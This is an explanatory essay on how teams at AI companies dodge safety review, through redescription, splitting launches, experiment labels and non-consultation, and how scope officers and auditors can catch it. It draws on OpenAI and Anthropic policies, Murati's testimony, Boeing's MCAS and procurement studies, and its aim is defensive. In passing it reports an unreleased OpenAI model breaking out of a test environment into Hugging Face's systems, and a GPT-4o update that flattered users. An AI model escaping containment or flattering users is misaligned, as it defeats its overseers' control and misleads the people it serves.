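# How product teams avoid safety review in AI companies, and how reviewers can find and prevent it

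## Review gates and the ways launches avoid them

A review gate is a requirement that named reviewers approve a launch before it goes ahead. AI companies have gates for safety, security, privacy and legal review. A launch can be a new model, a new feature on an existing model, a wider rollout, or an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) that only the company's own staff will use. Review takes time and can end in a refusal, so some teams look for ways around it. Evasion means arranging, describing or hiding work so that it does not get the review its risk calls for. Reviewers have trouble judging how common evasion is because they see only the launches that reach them.

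Wexcombe is a fictional company that sells an AI assistant and makes about 100 launches a quarter. A launch needs full review if it reaches more than 1% of users or if the model gains 5 points on a capability test, which is a fixed set of tasks that measures what a model can do. Full review takes 15 of the roughly 65 working days in a quarter, or 23%, which is a long time for a team with a launch date.

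### One launch from trigger to release

Suppose a team at Wexcombe has taught the assistant to read a user's email and send replies, and wants to release this feature to 20% of users. The review process begins with a trigger, the written condition that makes a launch subject to a review gate. Both of Wexcombe's triggers are thresholds, or triggers stated as numbers, and 20% is far above the 1% threshold. Companies can also write triggers in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires review of any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability, if no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only staff use them), and large changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. Anyone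 can check whether a launch crosses a numerical threshold, but a team can avoid review by staying just under it. This is harder to do when the trigger is written in words, though two honest people can disagree about what the words cover.

Someone then has to make the scope decision, which is whether the launch meets the trigger. For the email feature, this takes a minute. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, makes the final decision in unclear cases. But the committee can only settle doubts that reach it, so a team that sees no doubt, or mentions none, in effect makes the scope decision itself.

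Next the team gathers evidence, which at OpenAI goes into two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests of what the model can do, and the committee can also ask for slower work, such as having experts attack the model. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. Wexcombe's reviewers would ask more modest questions, such as what happens when a stranger's email contains instructions addressed to the assistant, and how often the assistant sends something the user would not have sent.

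Reviewers use that evidence to approve the launch, refuse it or ask for more evidence. OpenAI's committee can recommend deployment, request further tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

Approval can carry conditions. Wexcombe's reviewers might let the assistant draft replies for 20% of users but require those users to press "send" themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to writing down why it accepts a model's remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Reviewers at other companies could do the same with little effort. Without such a list, it is hard to tell when an old approval no longer applies.

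Release is the last stage, when the team turns the feature on. By then, what users get may differ from what the reviewers approved, and nobody will know unless someone compares the two. OpenAI provides for lighter evaluations at this stage, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions, and the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees severe risks for the purposes of EU law. It is less clear who does the analysis behind the recommendations. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies this and says its research leaders for cybersecurity,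 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, so two of them may need to hear about a launch that raises two kinds of risk.

The rules are also changing. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The early stages need safeguards because one of the company's unreleased models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review gate only at public release would have come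 too late to prevent that breach.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints board members. The board and the Trust must approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release. A release needs its own published risk analysis only if Anthropic judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for that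 phrase, so whether a release needs its own analysis depends heavily on judgment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy.

A California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI released three models without assigning the risk tiers its own framework promises. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies.

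These frameworks concern the gravest risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The email feature would fall far below that threshold, and companies publish much less about the reviews that handle ordinary launches. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023 for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), and eight of them had a review board for algorithms at their organisation. Five of the boards could stop a launch, by majority, unanimity or consensus, or through their chairs. The other three could only give advice, so they were not review gates. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), AI ethics staff describe a similar lack of authority over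 products. One of the three advisory boards, in a health organisation, looked at work only when developers asked, and no rule required them to ask. Eight boards are too few to show how common such arrangements are, but anyone auditing a review should first check that the reviewers have the power to stop a launch.

### Four forms of evasion

Each of the examples below is a way in which the Wexcombe team could get its email feature to users without the 15 days.

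- Redescription is evasion by describing a launch as something that needs no review. The team files the feature as a fix to the inbox display.
- Splitting is evasion by dividing a launch into parts that each stay below a threshold. The team files ten launches in ten countries, each reaching 0.8% of users.
- The experiment label is the classification of a launch as a test, preview, pilot or research, which brings lighter review. Real experiments deserve it, but the team gives it to a "preview" that any customer can switch on and that has no end date.
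- Non-consultation is going ahead without telling the specialists who would have reviewed the work. The team starts sending customers' emails to a new supplier, and the privacy lawyers never hear of it.

Redescription, splitting and a false experiment label all leave a record that a reviewer can compare with the product. Non-consultation may leave no record, so reviewers need other sources to find it. It resembles the use of shadow IT, which is technology that people use for work without the responsible department's knowledge or approval. When the technology is an AI system, it is called shadow AI.

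### What does not count as evasion

An override is an open, recorded decision by an authorised leader to launch against the reviewers' advice. Everyone can see who made the decision, even if it was a terrible one. OpenAI's rules allow overrides, since leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. A launch is harder to classify when a leader orders it before the reviewers have given any advice. Suppose a Wexcombe vice president, who has the authority to override, tells the team to launch on day 9 of the 15. If the vice president first writes to the reviewers and records the decision, the launch is close enough to an override that the reviewers should treat it as one. If the reviewers find out from the release notes, it was evasion, even if someone documents the decision afterwards.

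An honest mistake about scope leaves risky work unreviewed, just as evasion does. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 review that lists several small lapses by the company. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline that the policy defined ambiguously, and some of its tests had lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, clarified the rule and lengthened the interval to six months. These lapses look like mistakes rather than evasion because Anthropic reported them itself and fixed the ambiguous wording.

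OpenAI's escaped model is harder to classify. The company was not monitoring it, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is a safeguard rather than a review gate, but here too somebody had to decide whether the model was capable enough for the rule to apply. Nothing in Pachocki's account points to evasion. Still, the low estimate saved computing power, since the monitoring that OpenAI has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs takes roughly 20% more of it. The outcome alone doesn't show whether such an estimate was an honest mistake, so an auditor has to find out what people knew when they made it and whether anyone had argued for a higher one.

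A review gate should lead teams to change their designs in ways that lower the risk. If the team removes automatic sending, so that the assistant only drafts emails, and a lighter review then suffices, the system has worked. Suppose instead that the team keeps automatic sending but permanently limits the feature to 0.9% of users, all of them the largest business customers, who together send 30% of all email. Exposure is now below the threshold, but the risk has fallen by much less than the number of users. The team may have picked those customers because they asked for the feature, or because choosing them kept the feature under the threshold. Reviewers can act without knowing the motive. They can check whether the risk fell along with the number of users, and here it did not fall enough to justify skipping review.

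### Can stricter review leave more risk unseen?

People who complain about slow reviews often claim that making a review stricter can leave more risk unseen, because teams stop bringing their launches to it. The coverage rate, c, is the share of launches meeting the trigger that were reviewed, and d is the share of serious problems that reviewers find in a launch they review. If every launch has the same number of serious problems, reviewers find a share c × d of the total. Stricter review should raise d, so the claim holds only if c falls enough to lower c × d. For example, if d rises by a third, a fall of a quarter in c cancels the gain, and any larger fall leaves more problems unseen than before.

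A stricter review can find slightly fewer problems than a lighter one if teams bring in fewer launches. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of Wexcombe's 100 launches meet the trigger and each has one serious problem. Under a lighter review, teams bring in 36 of the 40, and reviewers find 60% of the problems, or 21.6. Under a stricter review, reviewers find 80%, but teams bring in only 26 launches, so reviewers find 20.8 problems. The stricter review would match the lighter one if teams brought in 27 of the 40 launches, a coverage rate of 67.5%.

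The launches that avoid review may also be the ones with the most problems, since a team that expects trouble has the most to gain from avoiding it. Suppose 10 of the 40 launches have two problems each and the other 30 have one each, for a total of 50, and the evading teams all come from the first group. If the stricter review loses all 10 of those launches, its coverage rate is 75%, comfortably above the break-even point, and reviewers find 24 problems. The lighter review loses only four of the 10 and finds 25.2. A coverage rate that counts every launch equally can therefore be high even when the most dangerous launches avoid review.

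The claim holds in a real company only if teams avoid review because it is strict. If they avoid it because of a fixed launch date, they may also avoid a lighter review, and loosening the rules would gain little. Strict review can also do good that neither c nor d measures, when a team that expects it builds a safer product before filing a form. If this effect is large enough, the claim fails even where coverage falls.

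Testing any of this requires a coverage rate, the share of eligible launches that were reviewed, and companies may not have one. Among the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues describe, measures of success included the number of approvals, the number of registered tools, overdue findings and, at one finance firm, the absence of public failures. None of the measures was the coverage rate. A company that calculates the rate from its own forms will overestimate it, because the forms won't show that a launch met the trigger if a team redescribed or split it. If Wexcombe's records show 30 launches that met the trigger and 30 reviews, the company will report full coverage, but if another 10 met it and nobody recorded that, the true rate is 75%.

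## Checking claims that a launch needs no review

Redescription happens at the scope decision, before any reviewer has looked at the product. If the person who reads the form believes that Wexcombe's email feature only fixes the inbox display, the review process ends there, and the company's records list the feature as a small fix that didn't need review. Someone outside the team has to compare the description with the product to catch this.

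### Making the scope decision

A company of Wexcombe's size could use the following procedure. The launching team describes the launch, and a few named people on the review side, called scope officers, decide whether it meets the trigger. Scope officers don't report to anyone responsible for the launch date. They answer within one working day, because a team that waits a week to hear that it needs no review will soon stop asking. Unclear cases go to the review committee, as they do at OpenAI, and so do appeals from teams that disagree with a decision. Excusing a launch that does meet the trigger requires an override, which scope officers can't grant.

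Teams have to file every launch, including the ones they think need no review, because otherwise they are deciding for themselves what is in scope. A scope officer who spent five minutes on each of Wexcombe's 100 launches a quarter would need a little over eight hours.

The record fits on one page:

- what the launch does, in plain words, and what the team calls it internally
- each trigger, with a yes or no and the fact that settles it
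- every framework that applies, with its version
- any exemption, with the name of the person who granted it and that person's own written words
- who made the decision, and when
- the changes that would cancel it, such as "this no longer holds if the assistant can send mail"

The scope officer then asks questions that someone could answer without knowing the launch's name:

- What can the system do after this launch that it couldn't do before?
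- Which of those things can it do without a person confirming them?
- What information does it read, where does that information go, and can a stranger put text in front of it?
- Who gets hurt if it goes wrong, including people who don't use the product?
- What does it rely on, and what happens when that fails?
- Has a review already covered this behaviour, and what has changed since?

For the "fix to the inbox display", the first question is enough. A display fix changes how messages look, and this launch lets the assistant send them. The scope officer can confirm this without relying on the team, because the new version asks customers for permission to send mail on their behalf, which no display fix needs. Test plans, data flows and draft announcements are also worth checking. If the marketing staff plan to tell customers that the assistant will answer their email, the form is wrong. A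 team can't answer any of the questions with a label like "minor update" or "experimental", the word Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

The form may be wrong by honest mistake, since an engineer who worked only on the display might sincerely believe its description of the launch. The scope officer can correct the form without deciding whether the error was deliberate, but should keep the original. Five wrong forms from the same team, each understating its launch, are reason to talk to the team's manager, although a single one is weak evidence of avoidance.

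### How Boeing described MCAS

Redescription is harder to catch when the description is partly true. Boeing's 737 MAX is a documented case. The plane, an update of an older airliner, had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any action by the pilot. The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim that also moved the stabiliser automatically, to help keep the aircraft's speed steady.

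Boeing wanted the MAX treated as a familiar aircraft so that pilots of the older 737 could switch to it after a short computer course. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes Boeing's notes of a June 2013 meeting. According to the notes, if staff emphasised that MCAS was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The notes include a proposal to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and use the name MCAS only inside the company. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed to this.

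The consequences for certification and training were serious. Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. At about the same time, Boeing was expanding MCAS to work at low speeds and to move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The FAA officials who decided on training did not know about the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

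Boeing's description was plausible because MCAS moved the same part of the tail as Speed Trim, so someone could honestly have said that it was related to an existing function. But asking what MCAS did would have shown that it acted in different conditions, could keep pushing against the pilot and depended on one sensor. The 2016 redesign should also have cancelled any earlier decision about how much scrutiny MCAS needed.

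The description was only one of several causes of the crashes. Boeing also chose to rely on one sensor and assumed that pilots would react within seconds, and a fuller review might still have missed those problems. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. The 2013 notes are still unusually good evidence of motive, because they give the extra certification and training as the reason for the wording.

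Scope officers can look for the same two signs. One is a launch with different names inside and outside the team, which is why the record includes the internal name. If Wexcombe's team calls its feature the "auto-reply agent" in planning meetings, the scope officer should ask why the team described it as a display fix on the form. The other sign is a discussion in which the team responds to the burden of review by changing the wording but not the product. Discussing that burden is fine if the team then changes the product instead.

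The Boeing employee who agreed to the wording was supposed to represent the FAA but worked for Boeing. A scope officer who reports to the head of product would have much the same conflict of interest.

### Exemptions that someone else is said to have granted

Sometimes the description is accurate, but the team says someone with authority has exempted the launch. The scope officer then has to find out what that person decided. Testimony about OpenAI in 2026 concerned such a claim.

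Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a video deposition shown in court on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

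After speaking with Altman, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a Verge report reproduced by techyes (2026). Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". AI Directory, a weaker source than the others, reports that she then made sure the model went through the board anyway.

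Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described a different outcome. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial, he contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they can't both be right about what happened to it. Murati was under oath, while Molo was arguing his client's case. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side had hired, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Molo had asked him to assume that the conduct occurred, so his opinion is not evidence that it did.

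Altman testified on May 12. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack his credibility. Altman said that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, and added: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His denial was general, and neither article includes a specific answer about the legal department or the safety board.

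No court has accepted or rejected Murati's sworn testimony, because the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On May 18 the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (PBS, 2026).

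An earlier story about OpenAI rests on reporting, with no oath behind it. It comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises an excerpt. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. (The excerpt also mentions a Microsoft test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the committee's approval.)

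In her 2026 court testimony, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, but Ortutay and O'Brien don't mention the three enhancements in their account of it. When she criticised Altman publicly in 2024, OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues, and cited an independent review that concluded the board did not fire him over product safety or security (Fortune, 2024). That reply concerns the reasons for the firing and doesn't establish how many enhancements the committee had approved.

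Murati did what a scope officer should do, which is to ask the person who supposedly granted the exemption. The check works whether or not anyone has lied. A lawyer might say that no law requires a review, for example, and by the third retelling this has become "legal says we don't need a review". Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but it could easily happen at Wexcombe. There, the check could go like this:

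1. Get a name. "Legal" can't confirm anything, but a particular lawyer can.
2. Write to that person directly, without going through the team, and ask an open question such as "What did you decide about this launch, and what did you know about it?" A busy person may say yes to "You're fine with this, right?" without reading further.
3. Check that this person had the power to grant the exemption. A lawyer can say whether the law requires a review, but the company's own rules may require one anyway, and they should name who can make exceptions.
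4. Give each feature its own line. If a team reports approval for three features and the committee approved one, two lines will be blank.
5. Treat the launch as needing review until the answer arrives.

Murati was a senior executive and could question the general counsel as a colleague. If the chief executive tells a junior scope officer that a launch is exempt, the officer is in a much harder position, and many people wouldn't question the claim. The check should therefore be automatic for every claimed exemption, whoever reports it, so that checking doesn't amount to an accusation. An automatic check won't help much if the chief executive can forbid it, so a company also needs outside oversight of its executives.

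### When two frameworks could apply

People can also agree that a launch needs review but disagree about which rules apply. This is the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accuses the company of breaking California's SB 53.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law. In it, the company commits to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI systems. Forlini reports that the three releases without tiers were the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes with its models, have no sections matching the four categories.

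OpenAI had evaluated these models under its other document, the Preparedness Framework. It told Forlini that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI seems to mean that the newer document describes work it already does under the older one. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so work done under it can't cover everything OpenAI promised in the newer document. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, adds that the law holds companies to rules they were free to choose.

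If the Midas Project is right about what the Preparedness Framework leaves out, it has the stronger argument on loss of control, because an evaluation that didn't cover a risk can't satisfy a commitment to assess it. The Midas Project's case is weaker on cyber offence, where OpenAI did publish Astra's "Critical" rating, though on a different scale. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. California's attorney general and the courts would have to decide whether that satisfies the law.

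This doesn't look like redescription, because OpenAI didn't present the models as needing no review and it published unflattering results. But the dispute shows how a risk can go unassessed when a company has two overlapping frameworks, since the staff working under each may assume that the other covers it. A scope officer can prevent this by listing every framework that applies and noting where the evidence for each requirement is. One test can count towards two frameworks. If a requirement has no evidence listed, someone has to do the work or explain in writing why the company doesn't need to.

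### Advance rulings and predictability

Product teams can fairly object that a scope officer's judgment is harder to predict than a numerical threshold. Under a 1% threshold, a team whose launch reaches 0.9% of users knows whether it needs full review. If a scope officer decides based on what the system does, the team may not know until it gets an answer, and another officer might have answered differently. Some teams will add the 15 days of full review to every schedule, and others will leave them out and hope they aren't needed.

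Wexcombe can remove much of this uncertainty by ruling in advance. A team describes what it intends to build, a scope officer decides whether it would need full review, and the company publishes the ruling to all staff with the facts and the reasoning. The US Internal Revenue Service has long done something similar. A taxpayer can ask it for a private letter ruling on a planned transaction and can generally rely on the answer, unless the request misstated or left out important facts. Other taxpayers can't use that letter as a precedent, but the agency also publishes revenue rulings that anyone in the same situation can rely on. Wexcombe's rulings should work like revenue rulings, so that any team in the same situation can rely on them, unless the original request misstated or left out important facts.

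Suppose Wexcombe has published two rulings. An assistant that drafts emails for the user to send gets a lighter review, and one that sends them by itself gets full review. A third team now wants its assistant to send each email after ten seconds unless the user cancels. Neither ruling covers this case, but the published reason for treating the first two differently was that a person has to act before a drafted email goes out. Nobody has to act in the third team's design, so the team can expect full review and plan for it, or switch to drafts before writing any code.

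Using past rulings as precedents creates problems. Teams may redescribe a different product in wording copied from a favourable ruling, so the scope officer has to compare the product itself with the facts of that ruling. Rulings also go out of date. One that Wexcombe made when its model could write a two-line reply may be unsafe to rely on once the model can run a whole mailbox, so a ruling should expire after a year, or sooner if the underlying model changes. A mistaken ruling does more damage when it becomes a precedent, because every similar launch after it skips review too. When several launches have relied on the same ruling, a second officer should look at it again.

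Wexcombe can also measure how unpredictable its decisions are by having two scope officers rule separately on the same 20 past launches. If they agree on 14, that is only about four more than if each had sent half the launches to review at random. The six they disagree on are the best candidates for published rulings, after which the officers can repeat the test with 20 different launches. If they still disagree about as often on some kind of launch after a few rounds, the objectors are right about that kind, and a threshold may work better for it, even though some teams will then keep their launches just below the threshold.

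## Finding launches split to stay below a threshold

A threshold makes scope decisions predictable, but it also means that a tiny difference between two changes can lead to a long delay for one of them. At Wexcombe, a change that raises the model's test score by 4.9 points can go out at once, while a change that raises it by 5 points waits 15 working days, even though it is hardly riskier. Economists call a jump like this a notch, and it gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold. Moving the threshold to 3 points would give them the same reason to stay just below 3.

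A team can get under a threshold by making the launch smaller, measuring it favourably or splitting it. Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large online services describes splitting as a familiar reaction to launch reviews. Developers begin to do fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" (turning on code that is already installed), and they divide products so that fewer features face review. The chapter describes the industry from the experience of its author, who founded Google's reliability group, and gives no figures.

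Separate reviews of the parts can miss a risk that only the combination creates. Suppose the Wexcombe team divides its email feature into three launches. The first lets the assistant read the inbox, the second lets it search the user's files, and the third lets it send mail. Someone reviewing only the first would see that the assistant reads text written by strangers but can do little in response. Once all three are on, a stranger can send an email instructing the assistant to find a contract and send it to an outside address. Reviewers of any one part would catch this only if they knew about the other two.

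OpenAI had this kind of problem in April 2025, though there was no sign that anyone was trying to avoid review. An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but it had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Reviewers need to evaluate changes together and know which behaviors to test for.

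### Contracts and takeovers just below the limit

The best evidence on how people respond to thresholds comes from public purchasing, where governments record the value of each contract. In July 2006 the Czech Republic introduced new limits on contract value, and officials no longer had to open tenders to all companies for contracts below them. They could instead choose which companies to invite, as long as they invited at least five. The officials also estimated each contract's value themselves.

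*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) compared contract values before and after the reform and found that they clustered just below the new limits. The figures here come from a 2015 draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, and the published article may have revised them. The draft covers more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. Within about $12,500 below the limit, the number of contracts rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The draft puts the total excess at 1,364 contracts, or 11% of those that used the new procedure. The clustering stayed at the legal limit while construction prices rose, which wouldn't have happened if the government had simply needed many projects of that size.

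Some of the officials were probably doing more than saving time. Among the manipulated contracts, the chance that the winner was an anonymous firm (one whose owners can't be traced) tripled. In construction this was a rise of about 3 percentage points, so most contracts just below the limit still went to firms with known owners. But when anonymous firms won these construction contracts, the final price relative to the official estimate was 8.9 percentage points higher than when other firms won. An official who only wanted to avoid paperwork would have no reason to prefer an anonymous firm or pay it more. However, the study can't show why any particular contract fell below the limit.

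A cluster of contracts just below a limit also doesn't show how they got there. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to find out using about 120,000 Colombian government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. Suppose the limit is $7,112 and an official expects to spend $7,250. The official can write down $6,900 instead (shifting) or make the purchase in two contracts of $4,000 (splitting). Colombian agencies with similar budgets can face different limits, so the researchers could compare agencies with a limit at a given value to agencies without one.

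At the lower of Colombia's two limits, the excess of contracts below the limit equaled 60% of the comparison group's contracts in that range, and the shortage above it equaled 57%. These figures nearly match, which suggests that most of these contracts had been shifted a short way across the limit. Splitting seems to have been more common at the higher limit, but the contracts that the researchers identified as split did not pile up there. Half of a large contract can fall anywhere below the limit, so an auditor who looks only for a pile-up can miss splitting.

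To identify split contracts, Ivars and Olave Cruz looked for contracts of the same type from the same agency, within seven days of each other, with similar durations and values within 30%. They call this method naive because an official could avoid detection by spacing the contracts further apart.

They found little harm around the lower limit. Manipulation had no clear effect on the number of bidders or on how often the same firms won, and agencies paid less. The paper is unfinished, with some planned checks still to be done. A plausible reason for the contrast with the Czech results is that Colombian agencies had to hold an auction on both sides of the limit, while Czech officials below the limit could choose who was allowed to bid. The harm from evading a threshold seems to depend on what the lighter procedure permits. Stricter procedures can also do harm. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker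 (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, found that making US defence agencies publicise contracts lowered prices but worsened cost overruns and delays.

Company takeovers show the same pattern. In the United States, buyers must notify the antitrust authorities before completing deals above a certain value. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the values that trigger review. These deals tended to have contract terms that gave more discretion to assign a low value. Afterwards, the buyers and their competitors had higher prices and margins. A product team has similar discretion if it can run a capability test several times and choose which score to report.

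A threshold can also be too high without anyone evading it. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* covers takeovers below the notification threshold in which the companies probably had not manipulated the deal's size. After these takeovers, investment in research still fell more than after other mergers, and the buyers faced less competition. If a launch below Wexcombe's threshold causes harm, the company should consider whether the threshold is too high before it looks for someone who evaded it.

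### Testing for a pile at Wexcombe

Wexcombe can test whether its own launches pile up just below the threshold. An auditor lists a year's launches, about 400, with the change in test score for each. The list has to include launches still waiting for review and those that reviewers refused. The auditor counts the launches in bands half a point wide and draws a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the two bands beside the threshold so that a pile there can't distort the curve. Suppose the curve predicts 20 launches from 4.5 up to 5 points and 20 from 5 up to 5.5, but the auditor finds 34 and 8.

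That is 14 more than expected below the threshold and 12 fewer above it. If the threshold made no difference, each of the 42 launches would be about as likely to land on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. By chance alone, 42 coin tosses give at least 34 heads about once in 29,000 tries. This calculation treats the launches as independent, so the auditor should check that the 34 don't include ten near-copies from one team.

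Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test can't be used to identify which launches the threshold affected. About 20 of the 34 launches would have been below the threshold anyway, so an auditor who accused all 34 teams would be wrong more often than right. The test also needs enough launches. If a smaller company had ten launches and expected five on each side of the threshold, it would still find at least eight below it by chance about once in 18 tries.

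Several innocent explanations are possible:

- **The scoring.** A test with few questions can produce only certain scores, and more of them may fall in the lower band. The auditor can repeat the count with wider bands and look for similar piles at other scores.
- **Missing launches.** If the list includes only released products, launches that reviewers delayed or refused will be missing from the upper band. This could explain the shortage above the threshold but not the extra 14 below it.
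- **A safer design.** Some teams may have removed an ability to stay under 5 points, which is fine if the risk fell too. The design history should show whether they did.
- **A common size.** Perhaps a supplier's regular update always adds 4.8 points. If so, the pile should have existed before Wexcombe adopted the threshold, and it should stay where it is if the threshold moves.

If none of these fits, reviewers can rerun the capability test on a sample of the 34. If most of the new scores are above 5, teams have probably been reporting their lowest runs. If the new scores match the reported ones, reviewers can then look for related launches that together make up a larger launch.

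The auditor should do that even when launches don't cluster just below the threshold, because a 12-point upgrade released as six 2-point changes adds nothing to either band.

### Counting related changes together

An aggregation rule requires the company to add related launches together before comparing them with a threshold. US law on cash deposits is a useful model because it has both an aggregation rule and a ban on splitting deposits, and only the ban depends on intent.

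Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during one business day. Transactions at different branches count together. If a shopkeeper deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon, and the bank knows both deposits are his, it must file the same report as for a single $12,000 deposit, whatever his reason for making two trips.

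The ban on structuring covers cash transactions arranged to evade the report, in any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions*. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court described structuring as "not inevitably nefarious" and required prosecutors to prove that a defendant had known it was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, as the Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person's purpose was to evade the report.

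A launch just below the threshold isn't proof that a team meant to avoid review. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarises October 2025 guidance from US regulators that banks need not report a transaction as suspicious solely because it is near $10,000. They need some reason to suspect unlawful activity. Similarly, Wexcombe's auditors should not treat a single launch at 4.9 points as suspicious unless they have some other reason to suspect the team of avoiding review.

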